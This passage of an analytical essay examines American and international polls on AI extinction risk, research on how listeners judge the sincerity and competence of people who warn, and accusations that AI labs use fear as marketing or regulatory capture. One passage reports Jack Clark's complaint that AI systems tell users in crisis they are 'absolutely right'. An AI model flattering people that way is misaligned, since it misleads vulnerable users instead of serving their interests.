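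Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a higher figure on 30 September, when 73% said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, so more will probably say they are concerned than rate the risk as moderate or greater. The higher figure therefore does not show that worry grew during the month. Americans in the poll were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most also worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to do so.

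Questions about speed differed even more. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the choice Politico's respondents faced.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
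| Politico/Public First | AI is good enough now, so pause to reduce risks, or continue for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | It is more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |

Reuters asked about slowing down without mentioning any downside, so the idea was easy to approve of. Politico asked about a stronger measure and reminded people of the benefits they might lose, which may explain why support was lower and opposition higher. It also attached a reason to each answer, so someone who wanted a pause but did not think AI was "good enough" had no matching option.

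CBS News reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most said that the United States needed AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. That would be difficult during a slowdown unless China slowed down too, so some of these people probably approve of slowing down in principle but would oppose it if America acted alone. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll, nearly half of Trump's voters thought the country should not fall behind others, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

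People answered much more cautiously when Reuters asked them to choose between safety and staying ahead, but few people would say they oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". Asking about a particular delay and a particular rival would test their priorities better. For the same reason, some of the 86% in the Quinnipiac poll who supported independent safety standards for AI companies may not support a standard that delays a product they want.

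Politico also commissioned the same questions in five other countries, polling more than 2,000 adults in each. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, so Americans are not unusually alarmed. Irtafax adds that between 22% and 33% considered the risk very low or non-existent, a minority that headlines about public fear tend to leave out.

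### Why the polls cannot show that the warnings worked

The polls came a few days after the warnings, and 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The polls cannot show whether the warnings frightened the public, because they don't measure what the same people would have said if nobody had warned them.

Many people were already worried about AI before Coxon's thread. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls before September 2025, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The questions differed from those in September 2026, so these polls can't show whether opinion has changed.

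Other things may also have contributed to the fear. The Hugging Face attack in July might have alarmed people even if researchers had said nothing. Anger about data centres was growing before the November elections. An Associated Press poll published on the same day as Politico's found that about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Warnings about extinction do not obviously explain that increase. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other respects, so economic worries may account for some of the fear.

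People already worried about AI are more likely to read about it, so those who followed the news would probably look more frightened than those who did not, even if the news had no effect. Interviewing the same people before and after the warnings would be better, though other events in the same weeks could also affect their answers. Pollsters could also ask a random half of their respondents to read a warning before answering, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines.

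People can also agree with a pollster's statements about AI but rarely think about it otherwise. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The September results described here do not show whether the warnings moved AI up that list, and a change in ranking matters more to a legislator than whether voters express concern when asked.

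Reuters and Ipsos have repeatedly asked people whether AI's effect on society is negative. The share who said so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about four, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

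## How listeners judge whether a warning is sincere and competent

Few people who heard the warnings of September 2026 could check them, because the most capable models were inside the labs and much of the argument about those models is technical. Listeners who can't check a warning tend to judge instead whether the speaker knows enough to be right and means what they say.

### Competence and honesty

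Source credibility is the extent to which listeners believe a speaker is both competent and honest. A speaker can be honest but incompetent, like a quack who believes in his cure, or competent but dishonest, like a skilled engineer who lies about the state of a bridge.

Employees of frontier labs seem competent to listeners because they work with models that outsiders have not seen and know how their companies train and test them. But their expertise is in building AI, while the most alarming claims are forecasts about future systems and how people will respond to them. Listeners may not notice when a warning goes beyond what the speaker knows from building AI.

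The same job also gives listeners a reason to doubt their honesty. Most lab employees have a financial interest in their company, so an employee who reassures the public may be protecting the share price, and one who alarms the public may be advertising the product's power. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives the similar example of an expert witness paid by the lawyers in a case. Jurors may accept that the witness knows the subject and still discount the testimony.

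Academics have an advantage here. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) cites a finding by Critchley that people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they thought more interested in personal gain. But a university post does not remove all suspicion. *There is not one public* (2026) cites a 2016 Pew Center survey in which only 23% of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

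*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning advanced systems. The listeners most likely to believe a lab's chief executive may therefore be the least receptive to a call for a slowdown. But this is only a correlation, and the survey cannot show how those people would react if an executive they trusted called for a slowdown.

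Even a distrusted speaker can have some influence. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources at first, but later separated the content from its source and accepted more of it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, though later experimenters could produce it only under certain conditions. If it applies to AI, someone who dismisses an executive's warning as salesmanship may remember the danger months later but forget who described it.

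### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a speaker with little prestige could persuade people by arguing against his own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* recounts that their speaker, a criminal, was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Readers could not attribute his opinion to self-interest, so they took his reasons more seriously.

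Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined this inference more closely in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

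The researchers varied what participants knew about the speaker. Some learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. Some learned that his audience was company workers, and others that it was environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

These details suggested two kinds of bias. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has given him a distorted picture of the facts, and a reporting bias if pressure from his audience makes him unwilling to say what he thinks. When the lawyer's background predicted his speech, participants considered him sincere but doubted that he was right. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they doubted that he was right and also considered him insincere. In both cases he persuaded fewer people than when he said something unexpected.

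Critics of AI warnings suspect an executive of a reporting bias if he tells worried legislators that he is worried too. They suspect safety researchers of a knowledge bias, because these researchers have spent years among people who expect disaster. Evan Hubinger's warning was predictable from his career, but Jacob Coxon's was not, because Coxon had worked almost entirely on making models more capable. For the same reason, a safety researcher who concluded that the danger was slight would be more persuasive than a chip manufacturer who said so.

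Wood notes that researchers did not always find this effect. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. The participants in the river experiment also began with neutral opinions. Wood predicted that an unexpected message would lose its advantage if it was very far from what listeners already thought, because they would find it hard to believe that the facts had led the speaker to that position. Someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd may likewise attribute a resignation to vanity or bad judgement before considering that the danger might be real.

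### Estimating sincerity

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a warning should change a listener's opinion of the speaker. "Sincere" here means that the speaker believes the danger is about as serious as they say.

Posterior odds of sincerity = prior odds of sincerity × (probability of the warning if sincere ÷ probability of the warning if insincere)

If sincere people are twice as likely as insincere people to give a certain warning, hearing it should double the listener's odds that the speaker is sincere. The odds before the warning are called the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are called the posterior odds.

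The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Among executives with shares to sell, perhaps 30% of those who feared a catastrophe would say so publicly, since the rest would worry about investors or staff. Perhaps 15% of those who did not fear one would give the same warning, to make their technology sound powerful or to influence regulation. Among employees, perhaps only 2% of those who feared a catastrophe would resign before any shares vested and then warn the public. Only 0.1% of the others would do so, because it would mean giving up a lot of money for a cause they did not believe in.

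| | Executive with shares to sell | Employee who leaves before shares vest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the warning if sincere | 30% | 2% |
| Probability of the warning if insincere | 15% | 0.1% |
| Ratio | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of sincerity, if the listener began at 50% | 67% | 95% |
| Chance of sincerity, if the listener began at 10% | 18% | 69% |

The employee's warning is much stronger evidence, even though very few sincere employees would give it, because its strength depends only on how many times more likely frightened employees are to give it than others. For the same reason, staying is almost no evidence that an employee is insincere. On these numbers, 98% of frightened employees and 99.9% of the others do not resign and warn the public.

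The last row shows why the same resignation can convince one person and leave another doubtful. They may agree on how much the resignation reveals, but one may have already trusted AI researchers more than the other did.

People who argue about an executive's motives mostly disagree about the second number in his column, the chance that an executive who felt no fear would still give the warning. A listener who thinks talk of extinction frightens investors away might lower it from 15% to 5%, which raises the ratio to 6 and the chance of sincerity from 67% to 86%. A listener who thinks such talk is good for business might raise it to 30%. The ratio is then 1, so the warning is no evidence either way. It would be evidence of insincerity only if executives who felt no fear were more likely to give warnings than executives who were afraid.

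Resigning before shares vest is evidence of sincerity because it is a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean what they said. The strength of this evidence depends on the cost the speaker expected when they acted, so Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal of OpenAI's exit terms is just as revealing even though the company later dropped them.

A sacrifice is a weaker signal of sincerity if the speaker hardly notices it or gets something in return. Coxon kept valuable shares in OpenAI and said the money barely affected his decision. Someone who resigns may also gain fame or a better position elsewhere. If such rewards would lead 0.5% of insincere employees to resign, instead of 0.1%, the ratio in the table falls from 20 to 4, and a listener who was 50% confident that the speaker was sincere should become 80% confident.

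Executives can give evidence of their sincerity without resigning, by accepting some risk or loss. Writing an essay about danger requires little sacrifice from its author. Letting in outside evaluators requires more from a company, because they may find something embarrassing, and delaying a profitable model requires more still. Listeners who doubt an executive's sincerity can reasonably give more weight to a delayed model than to another essay.

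### Sincere people can share an error

A listener who decides that a speaker is sincere still has to ask whether the speaker is right. People who argue about AI in public often skip this step.

The same rule applies when a listener is judging whether the danger is serious instead of whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose a sincere researcher has a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is serious and a 30% chance if it is not. One warning then doubles the odds that the danger is serious. Warnings from ten researchers who had reached their conclusions independently would double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, so a listener who began at 50% should become almost certain. But if all ten had accepted the same argument from the same colleague, their warnings would be little more evidence than one, because a flaw in the argument would mislead them all.

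The researchers who warn about AI fall between these extremes. Many of them read the same essays, know each other and work for companies that prefer to hire people who share their concerns. Others came to the subject separately. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began warning about them, so their agreement with safety researchers is more informative than another safety researcher's would be.

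People who dismiss the danger can share an error too. Engineers who have always been able to repair their systems after a failure may assume they always will be able to. An insincere warning can also be true, as when an executive exaggerates his fears to impress investors but happens to be right about the danger.

### Scientists who show fear or take a side

Many scientists worry that they will lose credibility if they show emotion or recommend a policy. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's ability to produce objective knowledge. An AI researcher who speaks out faces both risks, but most of the experiments measure only the public's reaction.

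They also mostly concern subjects other than AI. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested AI warnings by varying the message, but not whether an executive, an academic or a former employee gave it, or how frightened that person sounded. Their results therefore cannot show whom people believe. The closest evidence comes from climate science, where researchers also warn of a future danger and disagree about how to do it. But climate scientists have a much firmer consensus, and few work for companies that cause the problem.

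van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, tested the effect of showing emotion. They had 882 Americans read a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In one version he wrote that he was "extremely scared", in another he was confident about the future, and in a third he expressed no feelings. Readers then rated his credibility on a seven-point scale that covered both competence and honesty.

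Wilson's average credibility rating was 5.01 in the frightened version, 5.02 in the optimistic version and 4.86 in the neutral version. These differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of expressing fear, compared with the neutral version, from a loss of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.35. A large loss of credibility is therefore unlikely, at least after one blog post.

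Expressing fear did not achieve much either. Readers rated the frightened post as more emotionally intense than the neutral one (4.55 versus 3.87), but it did not make them significantly more concerned about climate change or more willing to act. If warnings about AI work the same way, Jack Clark lost little by telling an audience that he was "deeply afraid", but he also persuaded few people whom a calmer speech would not have persuaded.

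Half the participants read a version in which Wilson described his family's experience of a heatwave, and the rest read statistics about heatwaves. Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that scientists do best when they express emotion with a personal story and stay neutral with facts. Their evidence that this affects credibility is thin. Credibility differed significantly only between the optimistic and neutral versions of the personal story (5.18 against 4.70), and expressing fear made no significant difference with either kind of material.

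John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment on recommending policies in 2017. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that 1,235 Americans read a short biography of another fictional Wilson, described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. They then read one of six Facebook posts under his name. People trusted him less only when he recommended building nuclear power plants, and the loss of trust was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy study suggests*.

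Beall and colleagues, including Kotcher, then tested whether it mattered how controversial the proposal was. They gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by a Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. He gave only information, or added either a proposal that few people would object to or a controversial one. When he proposed a law requiring every American to have an annual flu jab, his credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Controversial proposals on marijuana and climate change had no significant effect, and the one on severe weather raised his credibility by 0.26 points. Uncontroversial proposals raised his credibility by nearly 0.3 points on severe weather and climate change, but had no significant effect on flu or marijuana.

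The results suggest that people object to particular proposals more than to advocacy in general. An AI researcher who demands a worldwide ban may therefore lose credibility, while one who asks for safety testing may not. Readers' beliefs about Wilson's motives, especially whether he wanted to serve the public and whether he wanted to persuade it, also helped to explain how they rated him. In earlier work that Beall and colleagues describe, a persuasive message increased trust among people who already believed that most climate scientists were trying to persuade them, and reduced it among people who expected only information.

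Protest appears to put a scientist's credibility at more risk than advocacy does. In the first study in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One was an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent, by 0.15 standard deviations, and slightly more hypocritical, by 0.10. Their ratings of the two scientists' honesty and sincerity did not differ, nor did their agreement with what each scientist said.

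The second study, with 636 people, compared a scientist whom police had arrested for trying to block a railway with one who taught and organised lectures. Participants rated the arrested scientist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower and the credibility of the scientist's findings 0.54 standard deviations lower (6.71 against 8.15 on a scale from 0 to 10). Trust in other scientists in the same field was 0.25 standard deviations lower. The losses were larger among people who were not on the left and people who trusted science less, the groups an activist most needs to persuade.

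The design may explain some of this loss. Participants who read about both scientists could compare them directly, which probably made the difference look larger than it would in ordinary life. In the first study, the other scientist also claimed to be "a neutral expert", while the activist admitted seeing no strong divide between research and politics, so participants may have reacted to these statements as well as to the rallies.

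In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found no such loss in an experiment with 2,856 Americans. Participants found a scientist who joined a climate protest just as credible as one who only endorsed it, whether the protest was a legal march or civil disobedience. The two results are compatible, because the experiment included no scientist who stayed out of the dispute, and participants may already have lowered their opinion of both scientists for taking a side. Neither endorsing the protest nor joining it increased public support for the activists or their cause.

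Taking a side in party politics can also lower trust in other scientists. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement considered American scientists in general less informed and less impartial. These losses were small, and much smaller than the loss of trust in the journal itself. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not rise significantly.

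### "If they believe it, why do they build it?"

Many listeners argue that warnings from people who work at frontier labs cannot be sincere, because a person who thought a machine had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not help to build it.

Listeners already hold other scientists to this standard. Van Eck and van der Meer cite research suggesting that climate scientists lose credibility if the public thinks they have a large carbon footprint. A scientist's flights make people wonder whether the scientist believes the evidence, even though flying does not change it. Listeners may also suspect hypocrisy on little evidence. In a study by Thürmer and colleagues, neither activist was described as breaking their own principles, but participants considered both more hypocritical than the scientists who did not protest.

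Working at a lab is some evidence against a researcher's sincerity. Suppose that half of the qualified researchers who feared extinction would accept a lab job, and that 90% of those who did not fear it would. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that a researcher's fear was real should lower that to 36% after learning that the researcher works at a lab. A single personal sacrifice that supports the warning could reverse this moderate drop. A listener whose starting figure already allowed for the job should not count it again.

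The drop is moderate because a frightened person can have a reason to build AI. The usual reason, which Coxon and Samuel Marks describe, is that a careful developer is better than a careless one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads the field and 10% if a careful one does. If a new, careful company would have a 30% chance of leading, founding it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But another competitor makes everyone hurry. If that haste adds two percentage points, the overall risk is 19% and founding the company was still worthwhile, but if it adds four, the risk is 21%, which is higher than if the company had never been founded.

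A sincere person could therefore work at a frontier lab, so the inconsistency objection does not prove dishonesty. However, nobody can measure the numbers this answer depends on, and the people who estimate them earn a great deal if they conclude they should keep building. They may deceive themselves without meaning to deceive others. In the terms of the river experiment, they would have a knowledge bias, and listeners could accept their sincerity while doubting their judgement.

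Every company can also answer that it will be more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's founders meant it to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to be more careful still. Each decision may have seemed reasonable at the time, but together they produced more companies competing to build the most capable models.

Some critics would object even if the calculation favoured building. Lowering the risk to everyone from 20% to 19% is a benefit, but the people exposed to the remaining 19% never agreed to it. A defender can reply that they did not agree to the 20% either, and that refusing to build would leave them with that higher risk. This reply holds only if the careless company would have gone ahead.

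The inconsistency objection matters most to listeners who cannot judge the technical arguments and have to rely on trust. Lab employees could earn some of that trust by stating in advance what evidence would make them stop building, and then stopping if it appeared. The statement alone would be weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company could make it too.

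## The charge that fear serves a business interest

People who doubt that lab executives mean their warnings often suggest that the motive is profit. The accusation combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a company gains from a warning, that it gives the warning in order to gain, and that the danger is imaginary. Proving the first does little to establish the other two. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) place themselves in a "fourth camp" of people who think that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone anyway.

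### What each version of the charge predicts

Critics have named several ways in which a company could gain by frightening people. Each implies that the company will behave differently.

| Alleged gain | What the company should do if the charge is right |
|---|---|
| The product looks powerful | Stress dangers that imply skill, such as hacking, and avoid faults that imply incompetence, such as invented facts |
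| New rules burden smaller rivals and open models | Support expensive requirements and resist exemptions for small companies |
| Its shares become more valuable | Warn most when it is raising money |
| Present harms get less attention | Bring up extinction when critics ask about bias, copyright or water use |

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings about AI's dangers serve as advertising. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects this charge but summarises the reasoning behind it, which is that an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to do a customer's office work.

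Jack Clark's 2025 speech partly fits this version. Clark said that he saw no technical obstacles to further progress, and that the frontier labs had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on infrastructure for training AI and would spend hundreds of billions the next. An investor could take that as a sales pitch. But he also mocked AI models' tendency to agree with everyone. When a friend in a manic episode says he is moving to Antarctica, Clark tells him to get some sleep, but a modern AI system might tell him he is absolutely right. Someone using danger purely as advertising would probably leave out a fault that makes the product look foolish.

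Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some firms within it, shapes rules for its own benefit. Rules that impose fixed costs can favour large firms over small ones. A compulsory $5 million audit would barely affect a company with revenue of $10 billion, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Exempting small companies removes most of this advantage, so a lab's position on exemptions is better evidence of its intentions than its general enthusiasm for regulation.

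The last version of the charge is that AI companies talk about extinction in order to distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that extinction headlines make individual readers care less about those harms, but a company might still hope that they do.

### The accusations of 2023

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying on a massive scale to capture AI regulation. Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

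Geoffrey Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and that this did not fit a conspiracy by big technology companies. His example counts against the idea that people fear extinction only when they profit from the fear. But it doesn't answer LeCun, because lobbyists can exploit a fear that other people hold sincerely. LeCun replied that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were helping such lobbyists without meaning to.

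LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a business interest. It let outsiders download its Llama models, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it more than most of its large competitors.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark's speech on X on 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published it. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which Sacks thought was damaging start-ups.

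Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer answer. He said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws, but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for Congress. The company had therefore supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

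He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This is only a partial answer, because a company could want start-ups that build apps on its models to succeed and those that train competing models to fail. The exemption is a stronger defence because it protects both kinds.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He also had a financial interest, as his venture capital firm, Greylock, had by his own account invested in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, but did not address the argument. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks with a single word, and eleven months later posted "Dario is right".

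Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, widened the accusation to an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to regulate the whole country through its influence in California. He had a point about California's reach, because most of America's leading labs are based there and a law that binds them affects users everywhere. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly to blame is harder to defend. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but one company's warnings can hardly explain such a lopsided vote, and many state AI laws deal with problems unrelated to extinction, such as deepfakes.

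Some observers accepted that Anthropic was sincere but still criticised it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate spin to judge that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but called the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira thinks that a company which builds AI while treating safety as a manageable problem "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On this view, Anthropic's conduct reassures people more than its warnings alarm them, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks accuses it of.

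### Which laws the labs supported

When legislators offered heavy regulation, the labs mostly did not welcome it, which counts against the charge that they had warned of extinction to win it. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, while suggesting that the rules spare smaller companies. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Altman may have thought the European rules addressed the wrong dangers, or he may have preferred rules that his company could help to write.

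California's SB 1047 was a clearer test of the charge. The 2024 bill would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. That threshold excluded almost every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic withheld its support from an early version, obtained amendments, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill. The governor vetoed it. So the companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement did not act together to obtain regulation, and OpenAI and Google resisted rules that would have applied mainly to companies like them.

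Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53 in 2025, according to Nolan. Its annual revenue was then running at $7 billion, 14 times the law's $500 million revenue threshold, so the law applied to it. Companies below the threshold that train the very largest models have some lighter duties, but few start-ups can afford to train such models.

A subtler form of capture remains possible. Anthropic already published safety protocols before SB 53 required them, so the law cost it little and forced less open competitors to do the same. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. But the rivals here were other large companies, not the start-ups Sacks had accused Anthropic of hurting. It would also be strange to condemn every company that asks legislators to require its own practices, since a company that believed in those practices would ask for the same thing.

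### Claude Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that the company instead gave access to 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

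Altman attacked the decision in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a Core Memory interview with him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that he called it "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on people, and offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million. According to HotNews.ro, he also accused some people of having long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. He accepted that some of their safety concerns were legitimate, but thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify such control.

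The bomb comparison is misleading in one respect, because a bomb-maker creates the danger, whereas the flaws Mythos finds are already in the software. Somebody with a similar model could find them too, so giving the companies that maintain widely used software a head start can protect people who never buy anything from Anthropic. But Altman was right that restricted access can be good for business, because it makes a product look exceptional and lets the seller choose its customers.

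About a week later, Altman announced that OpenAI would also limit its competing model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, at first to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply and submit their credentials, according to AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. He had said in the interview that some very dangerous models would need different kinds of release, so the decision did not strictly contradict him. But it makes it hard to treat restricted access as evidence of a marketing trick at one company and of prudence at the other. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* makes a similar complaint about Altman's words, since he had himself signed a warning about extinction and asked Congress for regulation.

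The technology writer Om Malik objected to the name of Anthropic's Mythos model in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026). The ancient Greeks contrasted *logos*, a claim that people can question, with *mythos*, a story that a community accepts without checking. Malik thinks the name encourages people to accept Anthropic's account of its model without checking it, and he calls the company's style "authority posing as confessional cosplay". He reads a great deal into a name, but his demand for evidence that outsiders can examine is reasonable, particularly for a model that most people are not allowed to use.

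In June, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A rival's similar result makes it less likely that Anthropic had made up the capability in order to sell its product. But reproducing known vulnerabilities is a different task from discovering new ones, so the scores cannot confirm everything Anthropic claimed in April.

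Axios also found that export controls were preventing Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI had gone ahead with its release. If Anthropic's warnings helped bring about those controls, they hurt its business even if they also advertised its models. Axios could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently, and Anthropic's quarrels with the Trump administration may explain it just as well as its warnings do.

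### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the fears were "made up", and Ng dismissed them as science fiction. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Chinese officials described the warnings as "fearmongering". The state-run Global Times called the proposed slowdown a way to "contain" Chinese developers.

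In a commercial version of that suspicion, which it labelled as speculation, Tom's Hardware suggested that Western labs might use safety rules to decide which models the West may use, and so shut out cheap Chinese competitors. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The ranking measures the volume of text processed, not revenue, so it favours cheap models. It also leaves out customers who buy directly from a lab. Even so, the competition is real enough to give Western companies a motive to exclude Chinese models.

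The slowdown would serve that motive only if it also covered competitors, because Chinese developers would catch up if the leading American labs slowed down alone. The details of a lab's proposal therefore matter more than the word "slowdown". Capital Brief reports that Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models and proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He also wanted the American government to keep advanced chips away from authoritarian states and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a frontier model.

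These proposals are the best support for the charge. A crackdown on distillation would protect the labs whose models others copy, and restrictions on chips would hold back Chinese competitors. Even equal testing may burden open models more, because a company can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A regulator might therefore reasonably demand more proof of safety from open models, which would benefit closed labs. But each measure also has a safety argument that doesn't depend on profit, so the commercial benefit alone doesn't show why Amodei proposed it. Amazon Web Services, part of one of Anthropic's largest investors, signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models, so even companies with a stake in Anthropic did not all support one commercial strategy.

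An agreement to slow down could also save the labs money, a motive critics mention less often. Each lab spends enormous sums to keep up with the others. If all of them slowed together, each could spend less without losing its position. The labs could therefore want such an agreement even if the danger were imaginary, which is one reason a regulator should oversee it.

The claim that warnings affect share prices is the hardest version of the charge to check. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so no market price could rise or fall when their chief executives spoke. Nvidia and Google's parent company did, but their share prices depend on many things besides the prospects of one lab. By late November Anthropic was worth half of what press reports had suggested before its stock market listing. This is poor evidence that the warnings either frightened investors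 or inflated the price, because the earlier figure was a guess and nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the warnings.

The timing of the warnings doesn't settle whether they serve a business interest. StationLM's *Deep Questions with Cal Newport* (2026) summarises a podcast from May in which Newport, a computer scientist, argued that apocalyptic talk looked bad for business and reflected the founders' beliefs. He thought executives were abandoning it because public opinion was worsening, journalists were sceptical and stock market listings were approaching. Four months later, with Anthropic's listing weeks away, its chief executive warned that AI agents might take over parts of the internet. If critics interpret both silence and alarm before a listing as attempts to raise the share price, nothing a company does could prove them wrong.

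### The panic that companies are said to cultivate

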